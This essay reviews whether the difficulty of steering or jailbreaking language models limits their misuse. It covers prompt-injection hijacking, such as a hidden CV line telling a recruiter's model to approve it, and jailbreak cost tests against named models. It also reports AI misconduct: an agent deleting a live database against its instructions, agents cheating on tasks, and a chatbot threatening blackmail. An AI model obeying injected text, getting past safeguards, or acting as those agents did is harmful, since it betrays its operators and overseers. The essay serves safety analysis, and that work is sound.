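# Does the difficulty of manipulating language models limit their use for serious harm?

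## What "hard to manipulate" means, and for whom

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which use tools over many steps to do things like run code, browse the web and send messages. The abilities that help a chemist or a programmer could also help somebody who wants to make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers. How much they help depends in part on whether that person can get the model to do what they want. According to one philosophical argument, misuse requires control, so a system nobody can steer would be of little use as a weapon. Developers make the more practical claim that their safeguards against harmful use prevent people from getting dangerous help. Critics of both positions reply that a determined person can still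 repurpose the system.

"Hard to manipulate" has several meanings. A model may be so erratic that even its rightful user can't rely on it. It may persistently refuse certain requests because its developer designed it to. And a model working for one person may be easy or hard for someone else to take over. These properties hinder different people, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

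### Steering reliability, safeguard robustness and hijacking

Steering reliability is how dependably a model does what its user intends over a whole task, whatever the user's purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. This definition becomes ambiguous when the user is malicious, because the developer and user then intend opposite things.

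In one everyday failure, the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite that incident as a reason to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. They had 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 each attempt the same tasks five times. Some tasks were general assistant work with files and web pages, and the rest were simulated customer service for an airline. In further runs, they reworded the instructions or made the tools fail at random. Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only a little more reliable, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in the assistant work.

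Those results need care when the user is a criminal. The study's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails; one that succeeds half the time scores 0. But somebody planning a crime would much rather have the coin-flipper than the dependable failure, provided he can tell a good run from a bad one and try again. A low score for consistency is therefore no direct measure of protection. (The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors by now.)

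Safeguard robustness is how much skill, time and money it takes to get a model to help with something its safeguards should block. An input that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. A chatbot will probably decline to write a text message that poses as a bank to get a stranger's password, but it should help a pensioner recognise such a message. Safeguards are supposed to hinder only the scammer, and they do so imperfectly. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, mention that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

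A model could score perfectly on refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, so a sensible test also has to count how often it refuses harmless ones. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rates models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The research organisation FAR.AI instead measures how much an attack costs. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two of the four leading models it tested were broken for under $300 each, while those of the other two held.

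Hijacking means making someone else's agent follow an outsider's instructions, usually by planting them in text the agent reads (prompt injection). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Conventional software can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the flaw completely. The recruiter, who operates the system and did nothing wrong, is the one at risk.

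Low steering reliability hinders every user, including someone who intends harm, while robust safeguards are designed to stop him in particular. Openness to hijacking is more of an opportunity for him, because it may let him take over an agent that somebody else has paid for and trusted with passwords. It can also work against him if his own agent reads text that a defender has planted.

Testers measure these properties separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has one benchmark for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, another for biological weapons, and a third for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is a failure of steering reliability. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Attackers hijacked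 Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did well on both cheating and hijacking. The properties may well occur together in practice, perhaps because the same developers work on all of them, but this isn't guaranteed.

### How developers train and guard a model

A newly trained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example requests with good answers, then have people rate its outputs and adjust it towards the ones they rate highly. Developers are roughly aiming for intent alignment, which means that the model tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. Success raises steering reliability for everyone, including poisoners.

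Developers train models to make exceptions to this obedience by much the same method. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's explainer from the GPT-4 era, describes how they add examples of irresponsible requests, paired with the responses they want. They also attack their own model with jailbreaks and train it to withstand them. Developers need examples of an attack to train against it, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers have so far kept finding new ways in. This sort of training changes what the model tends to do but mostly leaves its capabilities in place, including the knowledge of chemistry that a refusal withholds. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant material before training starts, but harmful and useful knowledge are hard to separate in a collection of that size.

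A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A request that fools the model must also get past the classifier, which has different weaknesses, and so must the model's answer. Elon Musk's company xAI says in its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that it trains its models to decline harmful requests, gives them standing instructions to do so, and applies classifiers to queries about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Account monitoring adds a consequence for failed attempts, because the developer can warn or ban users whose requests the filters keep blocking, as Clifford describes.

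All of this assumes that users reach the model through the developer, which depends on the type of access. A hosted model runs on the developer's machines and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can filter and log requests and ban users. With a fine-tuning service, customers also upload their own examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. This training can weaken the model's refusals, intentionally or by accident, but the developer can still inspect the examples and keep using its classifiers to monitor the copy.

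An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, run and retrain. Users can switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code, and Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the refusal training of several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. Developers also can't take a release back, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this as a reason for countries to manage the risk jointly. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers seldom document attempts to make these models resist tampering, or tests of whether they do.

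### Which harms, and which actors

Serious harm here means mass-casualty weapons, damaging cyberattacks, and large-scale fraud or repression. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence, and they concede that people will disagree about what is harmful. Their examples include the Chinese government's use of facial and voice recognition against the Uyghurs. Developers' safeguards cover some of these harms better than others. Of the dozen company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, nearly all cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, while unlawful surveillance gets less attention. As a result, there is far more testing of whether a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon than of whether it will help a government repress people.

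The obstacles also affect some actors more than others. A novice wants the model to supply skill he lacks, so he is poorly equipped to notice when its answer is wrong. A skilled criminal mostly wants speed and volume; he can correct mistakes, and a few hundred dollars for a jailbreak is an ordinary business expense. States have their own experts and can run open-weight models on their own hardware or train new ones, so another company's refusals need not delay them for long. The developer holds the parameters and can remove its own safeguards at any time, so of these properties only steering reliability could hinder it. Bengio and colleagues record an ongoing debate over whether dangerous capabilities chiefly make existing experts more efficient or give novices abilities they never had. The debate matters here because unreliable models probably hinder novices more than they hinder experts.

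### Four questions

Whether the difficulty of manipulating a model protects anyone from a given actor and a given harm comes down to four questions:

1. Can the actor get past the safeguards?
2. How much capability is left once he has?
3. Is the model reliable enough for the whole task?
4. Does it offer more than the best alternative?

A "yes" to one question proves little on its own, since a firm "no" to any other makes the model of little use to that actor for that purpose. That "no" may hold only until the next release.

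Getting past the safeguards once is seldom enough, because a serious project involves many requests. Testers therefore look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most requests in a whole category of harm. A jailbroken model can also be less accurate or skilled than it normally is, a loss called the jailbreak tax.

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others and with nobody correcting it. It will complete the whole job in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). If the user can make five attempts and recognise success, the chance of at least one good run rises to about 89%. Unreliability therefore protects best where failures are expensive, slow or hard to detect, as when someone has to grow and test a pathogen, and poorly against email fraud, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing.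 A human who checks each step can also raise the success rate by correcting errors. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about legitimate work, noting that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but unfit to run unattended.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the best alternative, whether that is a search engine, a specialised tool or a hired expert. Even large uplift on the part that a model can help with may not be enough to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell stress that many misuses also need things no AI supplies. For example, someone with instructions for making a toxin still needs the ingredients and somewhere to make it.

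*The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Sastry of OpenAI, sets out an earlier scheme of this kind. It divides the assessment of a possible misuse into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether the system can do the task even once, usually by having experts play the attacker. At the performance stage, they measure how well, reliably, cheaply and easily it can do the task, and whether it improves on other methods. At the observed use stage, they track who misuses the system in practice, for what and how often.

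Their criteria lie behind several of the four questions, and they are good on why a striking demonstration may mean little. In one exercise from 2023, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and policymakers took notice. Nobody had checked whether the students could have done as well with Google. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating for jailbreaks that also includes capability gains, along with scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports.)

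The four questions treat safeguards separately, whereas Goldstein and Sastry largely set them aside to concentrate on testing for misuse. They do warn that an attacker may have a version of the model without guardrails, and that recorded cases are a biased sample because people who are never caught may behave differently from those who leave a trace. They also write mainly about people using models and say little about agents that act by themselves.

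## The argument that misuse requires control, and the replies

Philosophers have tried to use first principles to settle part of the question of how reliable a model has to be for a whole task. To use a system for a crime, a person has to get it to do what they want. A system that pursues its own aims, or that nobody can control, would therefore seem useless for crime as well as for legitimate work.

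Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, develop this thought at length. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical future AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans. They add that something similar may hold for current systems, with less at stake. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. To misuse a system deliberately, an operator needs it to carry out his plan.
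2. A misaligned system doesn't reliably carry out its operator's plans.
3. So a misaligned system can't serve such plans.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that, at first glance, misusing an AI system seems to require control over it. An operator could not, for instance, set up a dictatorship with an AGI that wouldn't follow him. They also say from the start that the system has to be aligned only to a certain degree, which depends on the context. Most of the replies are about how high that degree is.

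They argue that because power and resources help with almost any goal, an AGI with the wrong goals may try to take control of humanity, while an AGI that follows its operator gives that power to the operator. They call this the AGI alignment dilemma, and they don't mean the argument that misuse requires control as reassurance. Even if that argument works, it shows only that an unsteerable system is hard to misuse, not that it is safe.

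The word "alignment" also makes premise 2 look more secure than it is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers mean by it. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, including through malicious use. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A model that competently helps a poisoner is aligned in the first sense but misaligned in the second, so the control argument works only if "misaligned" means something close to "unreliable".

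Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves use a definition close to intent alignment, which concerns what a system tries to do. But a model can try to help and still get the chemistry wrong. And a model with aims of its own can be dependable wherever those aims coincide with the operator's. For example, a model whose only aim was its user's approval would help a fraudster for as long as he approved. So premise 2 isn't true by definition, and people have to study actual systems to find out how unreliably those with the wrong goals behave, and on which tasks.

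### Whether easier control makes people less safe

Part of the worry about obedient AI concerns political power. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, considers an AGI that is fully intent-aligned, so that its abilities become its operators' power. Friederich expects that somebody would almost certainly exploit this power catastrophically in time, possibly causing human extinction or permanent dystopia. Rulers have so far depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, leak them or bungle them. An AGI that obediently did all of these people's work would end that dependence.

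As a remedy, Friederich suggests that liberal democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should develop it as a social project spanning generations, in which the AGI lives in symbiosis with humans and doesn't simply follow its operators' intentions. No single person could easily turn such a system into a weapon, because it wouldn't be trying to do what that person wanted. Friederich wants a system that doesn't obey individuals but still does people good, which is very different from one that is merely erratic. He offers only tentative ideas about what it would look like.

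Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, brings the worry closer to existing technology. A language agent, in this debate, combines a language model with text files that hold its goals, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, had argued that such agents make it less likely that humanity loses control of an AGI, because they ease three problems. (This is a different Goldstein from the co-author of the PPOu framework.)

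One problem is specifying the goal. Researchers once rewarded an agent for raising the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it flipped the brick over instead. Another problem is that a system may learn the wrong goal in training. An AI that learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept hoarding keys when keys were plentiful and chests were scarce. The last problem is that nobody can read an ordinary neural network's reasoning. An agent that receives its goal in plain words, applies common sense to it and writes down its plans should do better on all three.

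Yum accepts this but argues that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align it with harmful ones. Yum expects more people to build harmful systems as a result, and thinks the overall effect is probably bad for humanity. Armies, repressive governments and criminals have strong incentives to build such systems once they can. Yum thinks that until now the difficulty of the work, or at least its reputation for difficulty, has mostly limited it to people who can code.

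Yum compares AI to nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He concluded that a ban would have been extremely hard to enforce, and that humanity was lucky they were hard to make. Yum fears that language agents push AI towards Bostrom's scenario, in which a dangerous technology is easy to make.

Unreliability may also deter malicious people from trying. Yum imagines a powerful organisation that wants to build biological weapons with AI and has a capable enough system, but hesitates because the system might make unintended errors. If its leaders could read the agent's plans in plain language, they might go ahead. The deterrent depends on what they believe about the system, so a false impression of control could remove it just as well as real control. Yum offers this as a supposition, with no example of a group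 that held back for this reason, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Such deterrence would presumably work best on organisations with a lot to lose.

Replying to Yum in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini concedes that language agents make alignment easier, that malicious use is a serious risk, and that reducing the risk of losing control may increase the risk of misuse. The two disagree about whether the overall effect is bad. Yum lists good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer diagnosis and AI-based cyberattacks, and argues that the bad outweigh the good. Kirk-Giannini objects that one should instead compare a world that adopts the alignment strategy with one where AI research continues without it, and ask how much the strategy changes the probability and value of each outcome. Many of the outcomes Yum lists, such as surveillance and cancer detection,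 would hardly change, because they depend on advances in computer vision and language models that will probably arrive either way.

The list also leaves out the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to prevent, in which humans lose control of a powerful AI. Suppose, for illustration, that easier alignment raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by malicious users from 1% to 2% and lowers the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 5% to 3%. If the two would be equally bad and can't both happen, easier alignment doubles the risk from misuse but lowers the total risk from 6% to 5%. Yum's closest reply is that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when a program for writing Christmas carols produced nonsense. Kirk-Giannini considers these examples irrelevant, since people who fear misalignment worry about advanced agents that competently pursue unintended goals.

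The two nearly agree on whether poor steerability limits misuse, and neither denies that control helps malicious people. But the demand for a baseline weakens premise 1 in a way that Kirk-Giannini doesn't spell out. A government that uses facial recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd is using a narrow tool that doesn't have to carry out a plan or interpret instructions. This kind of misuse requires accuracy but hardly any steering, so the control argument barely applies to it. The argument applies best to agents that have to act on somebody's behalf for a long time.

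### How much control is enough

No existing model is perfectly aligned, but the ones people use are all at least partly under control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says that frontier companies still have no clear method for training models to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, though nobody had wanted it to. The same chatbot also answered many ordinary questions.

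Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat alignment as a matter of degree. Developers might align an AI enough to prevent it from taking over without making catastrophic misuse likely. They might also end up with a system that is still dangerous on its own but obeys often enough for somebody to misuse it. A single act of obedience from a very powerful AI could be catastrophic. Premise 2 is about what a system does reliably, so it does not rule out harms that need the system to comply only once.

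*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a simple way to think about the intermediate cases. It represents what a person can do with AI assistance as a function f(C_user, C_AI, X), where C_user is the person's unaided capability, C_AI is the AI's capability, and X is the person's outside access. The effect also depends on the task, the model's reliability and restrictions on its use. The formula is only schematic, but it corrects the all-or-nothing impression that the numbered argument gives. Lower reliability reduces what the person gains, but the gain may still be large.

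The chance of success depends heavily on the consequences of failure. In the previous section's hypothetical 20-step job, a model with 95% reliability per step succeeds in about 36% of attempts. If failures do little harm to the project and the operator can recognize them and try again, ten independent attempts produce at least one success with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.36)¹⁰, or about 99%. If the first failure ends the whole project, perhaps because it alerts the police, the probability stays at 36%.

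Most projects lie in between. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failure ends the project. The probability that an attempt fails but the operator can try again is then (1 − p)(1 − q). If nothing else limits the number of attempts, his chance of eventual success is p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]. With p at 36%, this is about 85% if one failure in ten ends the project and about 53% if half of them do. The table shows his chances at other levels of reliability.

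| Reliability per step | One attempt at 20 steps | Ten attempts, failures cheap and visible | Ten attempts, each failure ends the project half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% | 22% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% | 53% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Most of the protection is gone once a model reaches 90% reliability per step if failure has few consequences for the person misusing it. When the consequences are serious, much of the protection remains at 95%, but little remains at 99%. A small improvement in reliability per step can therefore make a large difference to someone whose plan has many steps.

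These figures overstate the attacker's chances in some respects. If he can't tell a good result from a bad one, ten attempts give him ten candidates, of which three or four probably work, and choosing one at random gives him only a 36% chance of success. Repeated attempts also help less if the model keeps making the same mistake; in the extreme case, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker with expertise, however, can have better chances than these figures. If he catches and corrects half of the model's errors, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and a single attempt succeeds about 60% of the time.

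Destructive aims may tolerate error better than constructive ones. Yum argues that causing harm is generally much easier than sustaining a benefit, and that malicious people can skip the testing and approval that slow down a tool for diagnosing cancer, for example. A fraudster may make a lot of money even if nine in ten messages fail, while a cancer test that missed that share of tumours wouldn't reach a hospital. Somebody who doesn't care who gets hurt can also accept side effects that would ruin a legitimate project.

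But only some destructive projects tolerate error. A conspirator planning a coup needs secrecy, and one careless message could expose him. A gang that demands a ransom for encrypted files has to be able to restore them if it wants later victims to pay. Someone who grows a pathogen may infect himself before anyone else. A project tolerates error when failed attempts do the attacker little harm and a crude result is good enough, and many destructive projects don't meet these conditions. Premise 1 is therefore partly empirical too. It is close to a truism that a deliberate plan needs some cooperation from the system, but how much it needs has to be established separately for each kind of harm. The mistakes that models made in real attacks are better evidence on this than any invented probability.

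### Plans that change, and systems that serve everyone

An operator's plans usually change, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish two ways a system's goals can match his. Under static alignment, the system's goals match the operator's now, whether or not they would still match if his changed. Under dynamic alignment, they keep matching as his change, either because the system's goal is to do whatever he currently wants or because something reliably updates the system's goals.

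A ruler might have an agent built to discredit one rival. A statically aligned agent can do this, but it may continue after the ruler has made peace with the rival and needs his support, and it is no help against the next rival. A dynamically aligned agent switches to the new target. Static alignment is enough for a plan that the operator can fix in advance, especially a short one, while dynamic alignment also supports plans with many stages that he revises along the way. Catastrophic misuse therefore seems less likely with a statically aligned system, although its goals may eventually match nobody's, which would bring back the danger of a takeover.

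Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether today's training methods produce the static or the dynamic kind. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since its behaviour changes whenever the instructions do, while training it on a collection of human preferences looks static, because the preferences are fixed when training ends. Current chatbots probably combine the two, since they follow whatever instruction comes next but their refusals are supposed to hold no matter who is asking. On this reading, a jailbreak removes a static restriction and leaves the dynamic instruction-following that the attacker wants.

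Another reply concerns whom the system is aligned with. Friederich argues that an intent-aligned AGI by definition does what its operators want, so they can use it against others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond by generalising the definition to a system whose goals match those of some group A. Such a system gives no weight to the aims of people outside A, so the members of A can use it at those people's expense. But if A contains every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter morally, misuse no longer follows from the definition of alignment.

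This shows that alignment as such needn't aid misuse. An AGI that gave proper weight to everyone's interests would have a reason to refuse the would-be dictator, and might be clever enough to resist his attempts to force it. It is less clear whether anyone would build such an AGI. Customers generally want assistants that do what they ask, and companies earn money by providing them. Some safety research also aims to make systems corrigible, which means that people can correct them from outside after building them, but this also lets people repurpose them.

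A system also won't necessarily keep the good goals it starts with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that many different people may be able to overwrite a system's tendencies with the same techniques that produced them. An AGI that started out serving everyone could end up serving whoever last retrained it, which would put even the people it was originally aligned with at risk.

### Turning obedience and harmlessness to other ends

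Critics of the control argument can accept that misuse requires control and still deny that the difficulty of controlling models protects anyone for long. Developers are working hard to make models more controllable, and the methods they invent also work for people who intend harm.

Some developers have acknowledged this. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, gives a model a list of written principles, which it uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The model's judgements then replace human ratings in a further round of training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the method as dual-use because it lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Anthropic's summary of the method repeats this point. The researchers add that the part of the method that uses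 revised answers as training examples may be especially accessible, because it doesn't require an efficient system for reinforcement learning (training by reward).

They also warn that less human feedback means less human observation, so developers may release models with faults nobody foresaw. Needing less human feedback might also help a developer with bad intentions, because he would no longer have to hire people who could object to the work or talk to a journalist about it.

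The clearest cases of repurposing so far involve censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods used to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb will work equally well to stop it from discussing a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot accordingly decline to discuss the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square.

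Each stage of development offers a different opportunity to misuse alignment. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect on what a model knows, but it requires enormous computing power and expertise. Later training takes less of both, and other people can undo it. Hidden instructions and filters on a finished product are the easiest to change and have the most superficial effect. Ball and Hackemann conclude that governments and the companies that train large models are in the best position to misuse alignment. They also mention Elon Musk, who announced that he would fix answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. They want alignment research to continue because it prevents serious harm.

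All of these are misuse by designers, or by governments that direct them, and should be treated separately from misuse by users. A user has to get past a finished model's refusals, and anyone who can send it messages can try. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that retraining requires at least a fine-tuning service, while changing the model's internal representations normally requires a designer's access. Someone who steals the parameters, or who downloads and retrains an open-weight model, is in the same position as a designer. Designers don't need a jailbreak. They may choose to train refusals that apply even to themselves, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this unstable because it depends on the designers' good will and a malevolent government could coerce them.

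Alignment can also help malicious users who play no part in training the model. A model trained to be helpful and honest gives everybody better answers, including answers about dangerous chemicals if its refusals fail. Training for harmlessness makes the model less useful to malicious users. Still, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a model with too little training in helpfulness and honesty would arguably be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse anything. This reasoning applies the control argument to the separate components of alignment.

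West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, go further and argue that the better developers align a model with good values, the easier they may make it for adversaries to turn the model towards opposing ones. They reason that a model can't learn what is good without learning what is bad, and that alignment training sharpens this distinction and separates it from everything else the model has learnt. An adversary may therefore be able to reverse the model's behaviour along that one dimension and leave its other abilities intact. He could do this by altering the model's internal state, its input or its output.

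In their most striking scenario, an autocratic state that can't afford to train its own chatbot sets up a website that passes its citizens' questions to a foreign commercial model. A small program then edits the answers to suit the regime before anybody reads them. The state relies on the commercial model for the hard part, answering the questions, but never tampers with it, and nothing sent to the model triggers its developer's safeguards.

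This works much better for changing slant than for obtaining knowledge. An editor can reverse the sympathies of a paragraph about the war in Ukraine, but it can't turn a refusal to explain the synthesis of a nerve agent into the synthesis. The paradox, like Yum's list, also has to be compared with a baseline, in this case a model trained only to be helpful. That model would write the propaganda on request, with no reversal needed. So even if a sharper sense of good and bad makes refusals easier to remove, the attacker still has to remove them, and he is no better off than if the developer had never trained the model to refuse. At most, the paradox is a reason to doubt that more of the same training will eventually make a model impossible to subvert.

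West and Aydin cite some theoretical and experimental support for the jailbreak version of the paradox, but their opinion article only sketches three examples, and they ask other researchers to investigate the idea systematically. Researchers could test whether, among otherwise similar models, those that distinguish most sharply between good and bad behaviour are the easiest to manipulate into behaving badly, as they should be if the paradox holds.

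The repurposing argument as a whole likewise combines a well-supported premise with some that remain unsettled. People can use alignment methods for opposite ends, and the Chinese lists of refusals show that some already do. How much this adds to the danger depends on who can get the necessary access, what resources they need, and how much skill the model retains afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse a contingent, empirical matter. They find it plausible that several current techniques increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques and that the subject is speculative. They add that alignment might be worthwhile even if the tradeoff were unavoidable.

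Their best candidate for avoiding the tradeoff is robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when people try to disturb it. This research doesn't give a model new goals or make it more obedient, so they see no comparably direct route from it to a misuse catastrophe. Ball and Hackemann would presumably worry more, since a censor also wants refusals that citizens can't get around. Specifying who is misusing the model largely resolves the disagreement. Robust refusals hinder a customer who wants help with a weapon, but if the developer or its government is doing the harm, they hinder people who might otherwise have got the truth out of the model.

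## Tests of how hard the safeguards of hosted models are to get past

A model's refusals hinder a customer who wants help with a weapon only if the model keeps refusing when he tries to get around them. To test this, researchers collect requests that a model should refuse, try to get answers anyway, and record how often they succeed and how much time or money it takes. For a hosted model, the results apply to the whole service, including its filters, only as it was on the day of the test, because the developer can change it at any time.

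### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI launched its leaderboard in July 2026 to compare developers' safeguards under identical conditions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests whose content is dangerous whoever asks, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half state a harmful aim openly.

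The researchers then built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known components. They made 1,000 by combining components at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. Trying every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each one on eight requests per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half on a larger sample, and those that passed that round on all 72 requests. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of a domain's requests.

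| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among the tester's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random candidates were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the tester's candidates. Someone with the tester's experience would usually need only one or two attempts.

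The dollar figures cover the developer's charges for running the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting anyone's bill. They are also averages over everything the random search found. Because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found are versions of the same idea, Timm and colleagues separately estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single one. Outside biology, this was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every variation they tried. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) reports a separate ranking that is similar at the extremes, with Fable 5 entering at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

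Biology was the exception, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. The software that graded the answers may well have overlooked some, however, which weakens this result. When the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the software had missed 24% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every candidate's successes, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the threshold. The miss rate can't have been that uniform, since ten of the tester's candidates counted as universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3 (and none on Grok 4.5).

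### Why finding nothing sets only a lower limit

Suppose a share r of all possible combinations of FAR.AI's components worked on Claude Fable 5. The chance of missing them all in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once r passes about 0.3%. So the random search makes it unlikely that more than three combinations in 1,000 work. But there are over 100 million combinations, so 0.3% of them would be over 300,000. The search shows that working jailbreaks of this kind are rare on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show that there are none. The $14,200 figure, which comes from the same reasoning, is roughly what an attacker would spend on average if working combinations were as common as the result allows.

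FAR.AI also used only static attacks, which an attacker prepares in advance and doesn't revise after seeing the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers automated attacks with 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and most of those that succeeded were adaptive.

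Human experts have done better than FAR.AI's search, which found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, which may explain part of the difference between the two results, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

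GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar history. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI and is one of the leaderboard's authors, so he has little reason to play down its results. The article gives no date for the jailbreak, which may be older than FAR.AI's test. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported.

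Both models that withstood FAR.AI's search had problems outside it. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted one of them, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions at the end of that month.

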